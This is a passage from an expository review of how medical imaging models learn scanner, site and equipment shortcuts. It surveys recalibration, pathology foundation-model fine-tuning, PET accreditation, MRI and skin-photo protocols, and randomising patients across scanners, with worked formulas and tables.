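The representation may not need to change. In the two-hospital example, a model gives two patients with the same shadow different probabilities of disease, 81 per cent at A and 17 per cent at B. Dividing each patient's predicted odds by the odds of disease at their hospital before seeing the image gives 10 for both, which is the strength of the evidence in the image. This correction leaves the network unchanged, but it requires knowing the patient's hospital and the prevalence of the disease there in the training data.

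Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, apply this idea to chest drains, which a model can use as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. In their training data, 75 per cent of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25 per cent of the others. After training, they recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. They tested the result on patients for whom the drain pointed to the correct diagnosis and on those for whom it pointed to the wrong one.

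| Network and dataset | Drain correct, before | Drain correct, after | Drain misleading, before | Drain misleading, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The AUROC of 0.995 depended heavily on the drains, so the drop from it does not mean the model became worse at diagnosis. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 shows that DenseNet had also learned useful signs of the disease, but its reliance on drains had obscured them. Kina and Petersen's methods outperformed all the other methods they tested, including an adversarial method and Just Train Twice.

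MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are large models pretrained on many kinds of medical image. Kina and Petersen left their encoders unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of each. The classifiers still used the drains despite the varied pretraining, though less than DenseNet did. After recalibration, both models did better when the drain was a misleading cue than when it was a correct one, so the recalibration may have overcorrected.

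The test sets had only 100 images, and a network had supplied many of the drain labels for CheXpert. Recalibration also normally keeps the patients within each group in the same order. It makes patients with and without drains comparable, but it doesn't improve the ranking among patients without drains, who are the most likely to have an undiagnosed collapsed lung.

To correct for the scanner, the software would need to know which machine took each new image. It could often get this from the file header, but it couldn't correct for a newly bought scanner until the hospital had collected enough diagnosed cases from it.

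### Foundation models for tissue slides

Developers of foundation models can try to reduce the acquisition signal once, before anyone trains a diagnostic model on the output. Kömen and colleagues built a benchmark, PathoROB, to measure how strongly these models represent the medical centre an image came from. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, the benchmark has about 100,000 tissue patches from 34 centres, in 28 biological classes.

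The benchmark's main measure is the robustness index. For each patch, the software finds the patches whose representations are most similar. It then counts the neighbours with the same class from another centre (SO), and those with another class from the same centre (OS):

robustness index = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

If 60 neighbours match only in class and 20 match only in centre, the index is 0.75. An index of 1 would mean that no neighbours matched only in centre.

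*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the 20 models Kömen and colleagues tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877. According to BIFOLD, a simple classifier could identify the centre from the models' output with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. In one case, a diagnostic model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. Models trained on more varied data did better, as did those trained on images together with text reports.

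Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) later raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 by giving them additional training, as described in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. Before this training, one of the models, Phikon-v2, grouped lymph node patches by medical centre and not by whether they contained cancer. Afterwards it grouped them by cancer and hardly at all by centre, even though none of the additional training data came from the five centres.

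Filiot and colleagues, who work for the company Waiv, don't explain their training method in their preprint. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a similar project in full. It uses a public dataset of 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners, so each place in the tissue appears in 91 versions. In each training step, the model gets a patch in one version and has to pick out the same place from 900 patches in another version. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so recognising either doesn't help. The training needs no diagnostic labels, and scanner and tissue type are unrelated because every scanner imaged the same tissue.

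The two projects reached similar scores on the models they had in common:

| Model | Index before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The contrastive project also tested its models on two scanners and three stains left out of training. Before fine-tuning, the models matched patches across scanners 75 to 98 per cent of the time, and afterwards more than 99 per cent of the time. Across stains, the range rose from 56–83 per cent to 88–93 per cent. The test used the same tissue locations as training, so it doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar tissue.

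Neither project lost much accuracy. The models that Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned scored slightly higher on average at predicting gene activity (a correlation of 0.411 instead of 0.398) and on a set of tasks using whole slides (56.6 instead of 54.9 out of 100). In the contrastive project, all seven models classified whole slides better, but several gave less accurate probabilities.

The contrastive project used the index to decide when to stop training, so its final scores are somewhat optimistic. The index also depends only on which patches are most similar overall. A representation can contain hundreds of numbers, and a few of them could identify the centre without changing which patches are most similar. A diagnostic model trained on confounded slides could use them.

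The evidence on adapting foundation models is also thin for medical imaging as a whole. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no method consistently better than the rest. Only 24.5 per cent of the studies had confirmed external validation, and only ten reported on calibration or uncertainty.

### Do these methods make removal unnecessary?

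There is good evidence that a model need not rely on a signal that remains in its images. When Zech and colleagues equalized pneumonia rates in data from two hospitals, and Bender and colleagues balanced artery disease between two devices, the models showed little sign of relying on the source, although the source was still easy to identify. If researchers know which device took each image and have enough diseased and healthy patients from each, rebalancing is probably a better first step than trying to erase every trace of the device.

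Rebalancing can't reliably remove a dependence whose cause nobody recorded. Suppose researchers balance their data by hospital, so that half of the patients at each are diseased. If a bedside unit at hospital A imaged 80 per cent of the diseased patients and 20 per cent of the healthy ones, a model that recognises the unit can still reach an AUROC of 0.80 within that hospital from that alone. Zech and colleagues learned of such equipment differences within Mount Sinai only after their experiments.

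Recording everything wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Badgeley and colleagues had 19 facts about each hip X-ray. Even if each fact had only two possible values, there would be more than 500,000 combinations to balance, but they had only 23,602 X-rays.

Removing part of an image doesn't depend on records in this way, because cropping out a corner removes everything in it, whether or not anyone knew it was there. Making images more alike can also help when there is no confounding to correct. The networks that Biondetti and colleagues trained only on General Electric scans could not have used the manufacturer as a shortcut, but they still did worse on Siemens scans, and rebalancing would not have prevented that.

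## What do standardised acquisition protocols fix before the image is taken?

Hospitals can also make images more alike by agreeing beforehand on how to take them. A standardised acquisition protocol specifies in writing the devices, settings, calibration and permitted tolerances. Medical societies and research groups wrote most of these protocols to make measurements such as tumour size or brain region volume comparable between hospitals, not to stop neural networks from recognising scanners. A scanner can meet every requirement and still produce images with its own noise texture.

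### What a protocol contains

Most protocols start with the permitted devices and their settings. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which has collected brain scans at many sites since 2004, publishes its settings in *MRI Scanner Protocols*, with files for General Electric (GE), Philips and Siemens scanners. In the file for one GE model, ADNI (2023) lists the settings for the localiser, a quick scan that shows the operator where the head is. The patient lies on their back and enters the scanner head first. The list also specifies the receiving coil, the pulse sequence, a field of view of 26 cm and slices 5 mm thick. The scans that researchers analyse have their own lists.

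Anyone who copies this many settings by hand will eventually make a mistake. AMP SCZ, a multi-site schizophrenia research programme, therefore sends each site an electronic file to load into the scanner and tells staff not to set up the protocol from a printout. Staff report any error messages or changes that appear when they load the file, then scan a phantom to test the result.

The patient's preparation can matter as much as the settings. Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The most common tracer is FDG, a sugar that many tumours take up faster than normal tissue. Patients fast before the scan because a recent meal would send more of the sugar into their muscles, and they rest for about an hour after the injection. A tumour scanned 50 minutes after the injection can give a different reading from the same tumour scanned after 90 minutes,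 even on the same machine.

The rest of a protocol mostly covers checks on the scanner and its images. It specifies which phantom to scan, the largest acceptable error, and how often to repeat the test. It also specifies what staff must record with each image and when to reject an image or a scanner.

### Calibrating a PET scanner

PET has some of the most detailed rules, because doctors use its numbers directly. The scanner measures radioactivity in kilobecquerels per millilitre (kBq/mL), where one kilobecquerel is a thousand radioactive decays per second. Doctors usually convert this to a standardised uptake value (SUV):

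SUV = concentration in the tissue ÷ (injected activity ÷ body weight)

If a patient weighing 70 kg receives 350,000 kBq, the average is 5 kBq per gram of body weight. A tumour that contains 25 kBq/mL then has an SUV of 5. If the SUV falls after chemotherapy, the treatment may be working, or the second scan may have been done on a machine that gives lower readings.

EARL, a body set up by the European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM), has accredited PET scanners since 2010. Its manual, EARL (2023), describes how to test a scanner's basic calibration. Staff fill a cylinder about 20 cm wide with water, inject roughly 70,000 kBq of radioactive fluorine, shake the cylinder to mix it thoroughly, and scan it for at least five minutes at each of two or more bed positions. They measure the radioactivity in the syringe before and after the injection because some of the fluorine stays in it.

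Suppose the cylinder holds 10 litres and all 70,000 kBq end up in the water, so the true concentration is 7 kBq/mL. If the scanner reads 7.5, it is about 7 per cent too high. It passes EARL's *18F, 68Ga, 89Zr Accreditation specifications*, which allow an error of 10 per cent in either direction. It would fail the 5 per cent limit that *Standardization of PET/CT Performance Requirements for Whole-Body Quantitative Imaging* (Sunderland, Boellaard and colleagues, 2025) proposes for clinical trials that rely on PET measurements. The paper reports that seven scanners stayed within 2 per cent over 12 years of monthly checks, so the stricter limit seems achievable.

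The "true" value can also be wrong. Fluorine-18 loses half its radioactivity every 110 minutes, so a clock that is ten minutes out changes the expected concentration by about 6 per cent. EARL requires hospitals to synchronise all the clocks, and Sunderland and colleagues recommend keeping them within a minute of the scanner's. Studies have also found that some of the instruments that measure the radioactivity in the syringe are wrong by 5 per cent to more than 20 per cent, and Sunderland and colleagues advise against trusting the manufacturer's default settings. This error cancels out of the SUV if a hospital uses the same instrument to calibrate the scanner and to measure each patient's injection, but many hospitals have several instruments.

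### Adjusting the reconstruction

A scanner can measure a large cylinder correctly and still misread a small tumour, because blur spreads the tumour's signal into the surrounding tissue. Hospitals therefore also scan a torso-shaped tank that contains six hollow spheres, from 10 to 37 mm wide. Following the manual, they fill the spheres with about 20 kBq/mL and the tank around them with about 2 kBq/mL. For each sphere,

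recovery coefficient = measured concentration ÷ true concentration

Suppose the staff take the measured concentration from the hottest voxel (three-dimensional pixel) in each sphere. They reconstruct the same scan three times, once without smoothing and twice with smoothing filters of different widths. The readings in this table are invented, but the permitted bands come from the standards 2 version of EARL's rules.

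| Sphere | Permitted band | No filter | 5 mm filter | 8 mm filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.52–0.88 | 22 kBq/mL (1.10) | 14 kBq/mL (0.70) | 9 kBq/mL (0.45) |
| 17 mm | 1.00–1.38 | 32 kBq/mL (1.60) | 24 kBq/mL (1.20) | 19 kBq/mL (0.95) |
| 37 mm | 1.05–1.29 | 28 kBq/mL (1.40) | 23 kBq/mL (1.15) | 22 kBq/mL (1.10) |

Without a filter, all three spheres are above their bands. With the 8 mm filter, the two smaller spheres are below theirs. The 5 mm filter puts all three within the bands, so the hospital would choose it and check the other spheres. Staff can also change how many steps the software takes to refine the image. More steps usually recover more of the signal from small objects but also increase the noise.

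The filter can have a large effect on a real scanner. In *Feasibility of state of the art PET/CT systems performance harmonisation*, Kaalep, Sera and colleagues (2018) tested several reconstructions on one Siemens machine. The average recovery coefficient for the hottest voxel was 1.56 without a filter and 1.09 with a 5 mm filter.

A coefficient above 1 means that the measured concentration is higher than the true one. The hottest voxel is hot partly because of random noise, and software that compensates for blur tends to overshoot at the edges of an object. The permitted band for the largest sphere starts at 1.05, so a scanner that measured exactly 20 kBq/mL there would fail. Kaalep and colleagues write that using the hottest voxel means accepting readings about 10 to 25 per cent too high for larger uniform objects. The bands are designed to make readings consistent across scanners, even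 if those readings are too high.

The recovery coefficient also mixes two kinds of error. Suppose the scanner with the 5 mm filter reads everything 10 per cent too high. Its reading for the 17 mm sphere rises from 24 to 26.4, and the coefficient from 1.20 to 1.32, although the blur is the same. Sunderland and colleagues recommend a measure that avoids this problem, the contrast recovery coefficient:

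contrast recovery = measured (sphere − background) ÷ background, divided by the true value of the same ratio

The true ratio is (20 − 2) ÷ 2 = 9. With a correct calibration, the measured ratio is (24 − 2) ÷ 2 = 11. If every reading is 10 per cent too high, the measured ratio is still (26.4 − 2.2) ÷ 2.2 = 11. The contrast recovery is 11 ÷ 9 = 1.22 in both cases. Because the calibration error doesn't affect it, a hospital can tell whether it needs to change the reconstruction or recalibrate the scanner.

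EARL, the European accreditation programme, began switching to contrast recovery in 2026 as part of an agreement with its American and Australasian counterparts. According to EANM (2025), accreditation methods, phantoms and limits had varied widely, which led to duplicate testing and inconsistent data.

### Keeping the accreditation

Hospitals repeat the cylinder test every three months and the sphere test every year. They also send new data after scanner repairs or updates. EARL requires unmodified image files, exported directly from the scanner, and analyses them centrally. If a hospital misses a deadline, EARL puts the scanner's accreditation on hold, and the hospital can try again the next quarter.

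Sunderland and colleagues recommend that a trained person also look at the phantom images, since an unexpected artifact may not affect any of the measurements. They would also let reviewers use judgement when, for example, one result is out of range because somebody only partly filled a sphere.

An accreditation covers one scanner and one way of reconstructing its images. In trials that require accreditation, the hospital must reconstruct patient images exactly as it did the phantom images, and give them a standard name in the file header, such as "EARL2_18F_AC". Doctors can still make a second reconstruction for their own viewing, so the hospital may store two versions of the same scan, only one of them harmonised. A researcher who trains a model on the other version gets little benefit from the accreditation, so the name is worth checking when collecting images.

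The standards the scanner met also matter. For the hottest voxel in the 17 mm sphere, the older standards 1 allow recovery coefficients of 0.73 to 1.01, while standards 2 allow 1.00 to 1.38, so the ranges hardly overlap. EARL's *18F PET/CT Accreditation* warns that images made under the two standards cannot be pooled. In November 2026, EARL introduced a prototype of standards 3 for very sensitive scanners, mainly those that cover a long stretch of the body at once. It still recommends standards 2 for clinical and research use on all scanners.

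### How much more alike did PET scanners become?

Kaalep, Sera and colleagues (2017), in *EANM/EARL FDG-PET/CT accreditation*, analysed data hospitals submitted for about 200 scanners between 2010 and 2016. In 5 per cent of 1,816 cylinder scans, the error exceeded 10 per cent. Hospitals corrected all of these problems after EARL told them, most within four weeks. This is probably the programme's clearest success, because such an error affects every patient's measurements until somebody notices.

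The results for the spheres are harder to interpret, because EARL approved submissions largely on whether their spheres met the criteria. Some of the difference between approved submissions and all submissions was therefore inevitable. In approved submissions, 12 per cent of the recovery coefficients based on average uptake were outside the permitted bands, compared with 30 per cent across all submissions. For coefficients based on the hottest voxel, the shares were 9 and 23 per cent. EARL approved 47 per cent of hospitals' first sphere scans and 68 per cent of their later ones, which is a fairer comparison. Even this may overstate the improvement, because 47 of the 200 scanners left the programme, some because hospitals replaced them.

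The 2018 study measured the variation between scanners directly. The researchers first made 15 reconstructions on four scanners from three manufacturers, then picked five that gave similar results. They asked 16 hospitals to use the same or similar settings on 18 other scanners. For each reconstruction, they averaged the recovery coefficients of the six spheres and calculated how much these averages varied, as a percentage of their mean.

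| Reconstructions | Variation, average uptake | Variation, hottest voxel |
|---|---|---|
| All 15, on four scanners | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| The five that matched best | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 23 on 18 other scanners | 6.6% | 6.3% |

Kaalep and colleagues chose the five best for their close agreement, so the results from the 18 other scanners are a better guide to what hospitals can expect. Those results suggest that shared settings cut the variation roughly in half. The starting variation is uncertain, though, because the researchers deliberately varied the first 15 reconstructions, and hospitals' usual settings may differ less. They also removed calibration errors before comparing the results, so the variation in clinical use would be larger.

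Under the permitted bands, one scanner can read the 17 mm sphere 38 per cent higher than another while both meet standards 2. That may be acceptable in a trial that scans each patient on the same machine before and after treatment, but a network could distinguish the machines by a much smaller difference.

### Profiles for CT and MRI

The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), a project of the Radiological Society of North America, wrote a separate specification, called a profile, for each measurement. QIBA (2023) lists profiles for small lung nodules and tumour volume in CT, and for liver stiffness and the movement of water through tissue in MRI. Each profile goes through public comment, then agreement among experts, and then field tests.

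A profile usually makes a claim about how precise the measurement will be if everyone follows the rules. Suppose that repeated scans of an unchanged tumour have a standard deviation of s. The difference between two scans then has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and 95 per cent of such differences are smaller than

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8 × s

A larger difference is therefore probably a real change. A proposed update to the profile for water movement puts this threshold at 8 per cent for brain lesions, 15 per cent for breast lesions, and 27 per cent for liver or prostate lesions. By the formula, a 27 per cent threshold means that repeated measurements of an unchanged liver lesion have a standard deviation of nearly 10 per cent. A doctor who measures a 20 per cent change in a liver lesion can't be confident that the lesion has changed.

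The rest of the profile sets out the requirements that the scanner, staff and analysis software must meet for the claim to hold. QIBA's 2020 profile for CT lung density, which doctors use to measure emphysema, includes conformance checklists. This measurement needs strict reconstruction rules because the choice of kernel alone can shift the densities, as in the emphysema study described earlier.

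A checklist is a weaker test than sending phantom scans to a central laboratory every three months. The Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition (QMIC), an independent organisation launched in November 2025 to expand QIBA's work, wants to make conformance easier to test. Carey writes in *Advancing precision medicine through quantitative imaging* that it plans to build phantom checks into hospitals' routine work and to have manufacturers offer suitable settings as scanner presets.

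Manufacturers may be reluctant to cooperate. Gudrun Zahlmann, one of QMIC's two presidents, told Carey that some settings that affect accuracy are part of proprietary reconstruction software, which companies regard as a competitive advantage. Hospitals would also have to follow the protocol even when their own radiologists prefer a different-looking image.

### Brain MRI for Alzheimer's research

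ADNI follows people for years to measure how their brains change, so its scans need to be comparable over time and between sites. According to *Design and validation of the ADNI MR protocol* (2024), the current protocol has nine MRI sequences and aims to stay consistent with two decades of earlier data while adopting new technology. Some sequences need the latest hardware or software, and sites add them as upgrades become available, so different sites may be collecting different sets of images at any given time.

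The protocol doesn't give every scanner identical settings either. Manufacturers build their machines differently, so the same setting can produce different images on different machines. Protocol designers may have to choose different settings to get similar contrast between tissues. This may explain why the flip angle differed between manufacturers in the harmonised brain-scan study mentioned earlier.

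Acquisition protocols can include checks on both the scanner and each participant's scan. According to ADNI, the first phase of its study included phantom scans, and a local radiologist or other clinician reads each participant's scan. ADNI's *Multisite Scanning Manual* (2010) covers phantom scans after the participant has left, how sites learn the phantom results, and requests for repeat scans. In a related Alzheimer's study, sites qualify by scanning both a phantom and a volunteer, according to the *MRI Procedures Manual*. The volunteer scan is useful because a phantom doesn't move or have the contrast of living brain tissue.

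Even with all these checks, ADNI advises researchers to assume that a participant's scans from before and after a change of scanner are not compatible. If a brain region shrinks by 1 per cent a year and a new scanner makes it look 2 per cent smaller than the old one did, the replacement would look like two extra years of disease. Participants at a site that replaced its scanner would then seem to be getting worse faster than those at a site that didn't.

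### Skin photographs

Dermatology has nothing as strict as PET accreditation. A 2015 review, *Technology and Technique Standards for Camera-Acquired Digital Dermatologic Images*, found many recommendations about resolution, lighting, colour calibration, compression and the patient's pose, but no universal standard that anyone had tested and adopted.

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which supplied the public photographs used in several of the experiments described earlier, then tried to produce one. *Technique Standards for Skin Lesion Imaging* (2017) describes five rounds in which ISIC members rated proposed rules until they largely agreed. The rules cover photographs of the whole body, a body region, a single mole, and a mole seen through a dermatoscope. The group's task, according to ISIC's *Technique Working Group*, is to recommend standards and encourage people to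 adopt them. ISIC can't put a clinic's camera on hold, as EARL can with a scanner, so a photograph in a public collection may not follow any of the rules.

Under a careful protocol for skin photographs, the photographer first controls the light by using the same lamp or flash every time, blocking daylight and turning off automatic exposure, which would brighten dark skin and darken pale skin. In dermoscopy, the protocol also has to state whether the light is polarised, since colour correction can't undo that choice. A clinic can avoid the choice by taking both kinds of photograph.

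Next, a protocol can fix the camera's distance from the skin. Doubling the distance halves the mole's width in pixels and, if the light comes from a small lamp attached to the camera, reduces the light reaching the skin to about a quarter. A spacer can keep the distance constant, and a ruler in the picture lets someone check the scale. But the ruler has to be in every photograph. If doctors include a ruler or colour chart only for moles that worry them, a model can use its presence as a shortcut to predict the diagnosis.

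To set the white balance, the photographer takes a picture of a neutral grey card, which should have equal amounts of red, green and blue. If the camera records red, green and blue values of 200, 180 and 150, the software multiplies red by 0.9 and blue by 1.2 so that all three equal 180. It then uses the same multipliers for every photograph taken in that light.

### Fitting a colour correction

White balance makes grey look grey, but other colours can still be wrong. The filters in a camera overlap, so some green light is recorded as red, and the overlap differs between models. To correct this, the photographer takes a picture of a chart with patches of known colour. The software then looks for three numbers, a, b and c, such that

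corrected red = a × red + b × green + c × blue

It finds another three numbers for green and three for blue. Together these nine numbers form the colour-correction matrix.

To see how the fitting works, ignore blue for a moment and use only two patches. The camera records the first patch as 150 red and 60 green, and its true red value is 168. It records the second as 70 red and 140 green, and its true red value is 56. Therefore

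150a + 60b = 168

70a + 140b = 56

The solution is a = 1.2 and b = −0.2. The negative b subtracts some of the green light that leaked into the red channel. Because a and b add up to 1, a grey patch with 100 in both channels stays at 100, and the white balance is still correct.

A common chart has 24 patches, which gives 72 equations for only nine unknown numbers. No matrix will satisfy all of them exactly, because of noise and because real cameras don't mix colours in such a simple way. The software therefore chooses the matrix with the smallest total squared error. If C is a table of the camera's values, with a row for each colour channel and a column for each patch, and K is the same table with the true values, the best matrix is

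M = KCᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. The values in both tables have to be proportional to the amount of light. Ordinary JPEG photographs have a brightness curve applied to them, which the software must first undo.

The conditions in which the chart was photographed limit how accurate the correction can be. One matrix applies to the whole image, so it can't correct for a lamp that lights one side more than the other. Skin and printed ink also reflect light differently, and two surfaces that look identical to one camera can look different to another. A matrix that is right for every patch on the chart may therefore still give slightly wrong skin colours. A clinic can test the correction on patches it didn't use to fit the matrix, and repeat the test whenever it changes the lamp or the camera.

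### Slide scanners

Laboratories can calibrate the colour of a slide scanner in much the same way, by scanning a glass slide with small coloured patches instead of a printed chart. An instrument has already measured how much light of each wavelength passes through every patch, so the true colours are known. Software compares the true colours with the scanner's values and creates a colour profile, which a viewing program uses to correct the images. The monitor needs its own calibration, or the pathologist will still see the wrong colours.

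To check the scanner later, staff scan the slide again and calculate the difference between the measured and true colour of each patch. A common measure describes a colour by its lightness (L), its position between green and red (a), and its position between blue and yellow (b):

colour difference = √(difference in L² + difference in a² + difference in b²)

If a purple patch should have the values 60, 30 and −20 but the scanner gives 62, 27 and −14, the difference is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. People start to notice a difference at roughly 2, so a laboratory would probably recalibrate this scanner. A laboratory that wants pathologists to see the same colours on every scanner has little reason to set its limit much below 2, but a network can detect smaller differences by combining thousands of pixels.

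The calibration also covers only the scanner. If one laboratory leaves its tissue in the stain for longer than another, its slides will be darker, and a perfectly calibrated scanner will record that difference accurately. To reduce the difference, laboratories would have to standardise how they cut, fix and stain the tissue.

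## Is standardised acquisition enough?

Standardised acquisition makes images from different hospitals more alike, but it hasn't removed all the differences. In several large brain-imaging projects with shared protocols, researchers could still identify the hospital or scanner from the images. Whether these differences mislead a diagnostic model depends mostly on which patients are scanned on which machine, and imaging protocols usually don't cover that.

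### Recognising the scanner under a shared protocol

In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They passed scans from three collections through two foundation models and trained simple classifiers to identify each scan's site from the models' output. The sites in one collection, FBIRN, followed a protocol designed to minimise differences between them, while the other two collections pooled scans made under different protocols. The table shows the best result for each collection.

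| Collection | Sites | Protocol | Site identified correctly | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN (schizophrenia) | 7 | Shared | 57% | 14% |
| ADHD-200 (attention deficit disorder) | 9 | Mixed | 94% | 11% |
| ABIDE I (autism) | 17 | Mixed | 89% | 6% |

The shared protocol probably explains part of the gap, but the collections also differ in size and in the people scanned. Even within FBIRN, one site used a General Electric scanner that measured along a spiral path, while most of the others used Siemens scanners that measured in straight lines. The classifiers used only 20 numbers per person, so a more thorough analysis might identify the sites more often.

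Networks that use the whole scan can do much better. Kushol and colleagues' network identified the scanner manufacturer over 98 per cent of the time in a study with a harmonised protocol, although there were only three possible manufacturers.

ADNI, the Alzheimer's initiative, is a similar case. Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.89 for recognising its Siemens scanners, but they used scans from ADNI's first phase, when field strength and other scanner properties varied more than they did later. The figure may therefore be too high for newer ADNI scans.

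The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study follows more than 10,000 American children at 21 sites, with protocols matched across three scanner manufacturers. In *Detecting and harmonizing scanner differences in the ABCD study*, Nielson, Pereira and colleagues could still detect the manufacturer, model and even individual scanner from the study's functional MRI results. In a follow-up, *Detecting and harmonizing scanner and site differences in the ABCD study* (2019), they found that differences between scanners were about as large as the effects of age and sex. But the children were all about the same age, so the effect of age was bound to be small. *Harmonized diffusion MRI data and white matter measures* attributes the remaining differences partly to manufacturers' design choices, which users can't change.

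Two other studies are often cited on this question, but neither tested sites that had agreed on one protocol. In *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020) combined 35,320 brain scans from 17 studies. Using measurements of volume and thickness, they correctly identified which study a scan came from 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for random guessing. Using only age and sex, they were right 37.9 per cent of the time, so much of the signal came from differences in who took part.

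Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, removed most of that influence. They took 296 people from each of two British studies, matched them by age and sex, and processed all the brain scans the same way. The studies used very similar protocols and different models of Siemens scanner with the same field strength. A classifier still identified the right study 97 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers aligned the scans.

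### Identical scanners at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a health study of British adults, has standardised image acquisition more than most projects. Its four imaging centres use the same scanner model, software and settings, according to *Cohort profile*. Staff follow the same procedures, and a full-time physicist monitors the MRI scanners at all four centres.

*Mapping brain endophenotypes associated with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis genetic risk* nevertheless reports subtle differences between centres and a slow drift over time. *Multimodal MRI marker of cognition* adjusts its measurements for the centre and date of the scan. These adjustments are sensible, but they don't show how accurately a network could identify the centre.

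The best evidence in favour of identical equipment comes from *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes*, in which eight volunteers had UK Biobank-style scans at four sites. Measurements of brain structure hardly differed between the sites with Siemens scanners, but the one General Electric scanner produced noisier images of all eight people. Eight people are too few to rule out small differences, and a network can use details that these measurements leave out. The photoacoustic scanners described earlier had distinct fingerprints even though they were the same model.

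### Which patients go on which scanner

A recognisable scanner does little harm if it images diseased and healthy people in equal proportions. Tao and colleagues tested a schizophrenia classifier on scans from two FBIRN sites that followed the shared protocol. It was right 62.5 per cent of the time when both sites supplied patients and healthy people, but every time when all the patients came from one site and all the healthy people from the other. It could also tell the two sites' healthy people apart every time, so recognising the site was enough for a perfect score.

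Glocker and colleagues found the same effect when they trained classifiers to distinguish women's brains from men's. Accuracy was 83 per cent on balanced data, with both sexes from both studies, and 95 per cent on confounded data, with all the women from one study and all the men from the other. They then rescaled every brain to a standard size, which removed a real difference between the sexes. Accuracy fell to 80 per cent on the balanced data but rose to 99 per cent on the confounded data.

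Suppose a study will image 100 diseased and 100 healthy people on two scanners, with 100 people on each. If a specialist clinic recruits the patients and a university recruits the healthy volunteers, most people will go to the nearest scanner. Scanner A might then image 90 diseased and 10 healthy people, and scanner B the reverse. The correlation between scanner and diagnosis is

φ = (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 0.80

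The researchers could instead toss a coin for each person. This gives a φ of 0 on average, but in a study of 200 people φ typically differs from 0 by about 0.07 by chance, and in about one study in twenty it will differ by more than 0.14. They can avoid this by randomising in blocks, where they send two of every four diseased people to A and two to B, in random order, and do the same for every four healthy people.

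| Plan | Diseased on A | Diseased on B | Healthy on A | Healthy on B | φ | AUROC, scanner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate recruitment | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Coin toss, unlucky result | 57 | 43 | 43 | 57 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Random blocks of four | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Researchers can block by diagnosis only if they know it before the scan. If the scan is part of the diagnosis, they can block by what the referring doctor suspects instead, which should still keep φ small. They can't randomise patients who are too ill to leave the ward, so they would have to image some healthier patients with the portable unit as well.

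Large projects don't always achieve this balance. *Machine Learning Recognizes Stages of Parkinson's Disease Using Magnetic Resonance Imaging* used data from 168 people in a multi-site Parkinson's study and acknowledges that the patient groups were unevenly spread across scanners, which can inflate accuracy.

Recruiting everyone in the same way may give much weaker results. The ABCD study recruited children through schools, whether or not they had a diagnosis. In *Can we diagnose mental disorders in children?*, the best model for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had an AUROC of only 0.567 on ABCD brain scans. Reviews of earlier studies, mostly of adults, report an average accuracy above 77 per cent. Confounding may explain part of that difference, but children found through schools may also have milder symptoms than patients from clinics, and small studies often overestimate accuracy.

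### Scanning order, updates and repairs

Even when diagnoses are perfectly balanced across scanners, software versions can be confounded with diagnosis if the study scans diseased people first. Suppose scanners A and B each image 50 diseased people from January to June and 50 healthy people from July to December. The φ between scanner and diagnosis is 0. If both scanners get a software update at the end of June, all the diseased people's scans come from the old version and all the healthy people's scans come from the new one, so the φ between version and diagnosis is 1.

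If the update comes at the end of September, the old version will have imaged all 100 diseased people and 50 healthy ones, and the new version the other 50 healthy people:

φ = (100 × 50 − 50 × 0) ÷ √(150 × 50 × 100 × 100) ≈ 0.58

Recognising the software version would then give an AUROC of 0.75.

A gradual change has a similar effect. On average, the healthy people are scanned six months later, so if brightness increases by 0.5 per cent a month, their images will be about 3 per cent brighter. Scanning both groups throughout the year, in random order, prevents this. Strictly alternating between the groups would also spread them over the year, but if diseased people always came in the morning and healthy people in the afternoon, the time of day could become a cue.

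Scanner upgrades are unavoidable in long studies and can change image contrast even if the settings stay the same, according to *MAGNIMS consensus recommendations*, which covers brain measurements in multiple sclerosis. If hospitals log every update and repair, researchers can treat the periods before and after each one as two different scanners and check whether both periods include diseased and healthy people.

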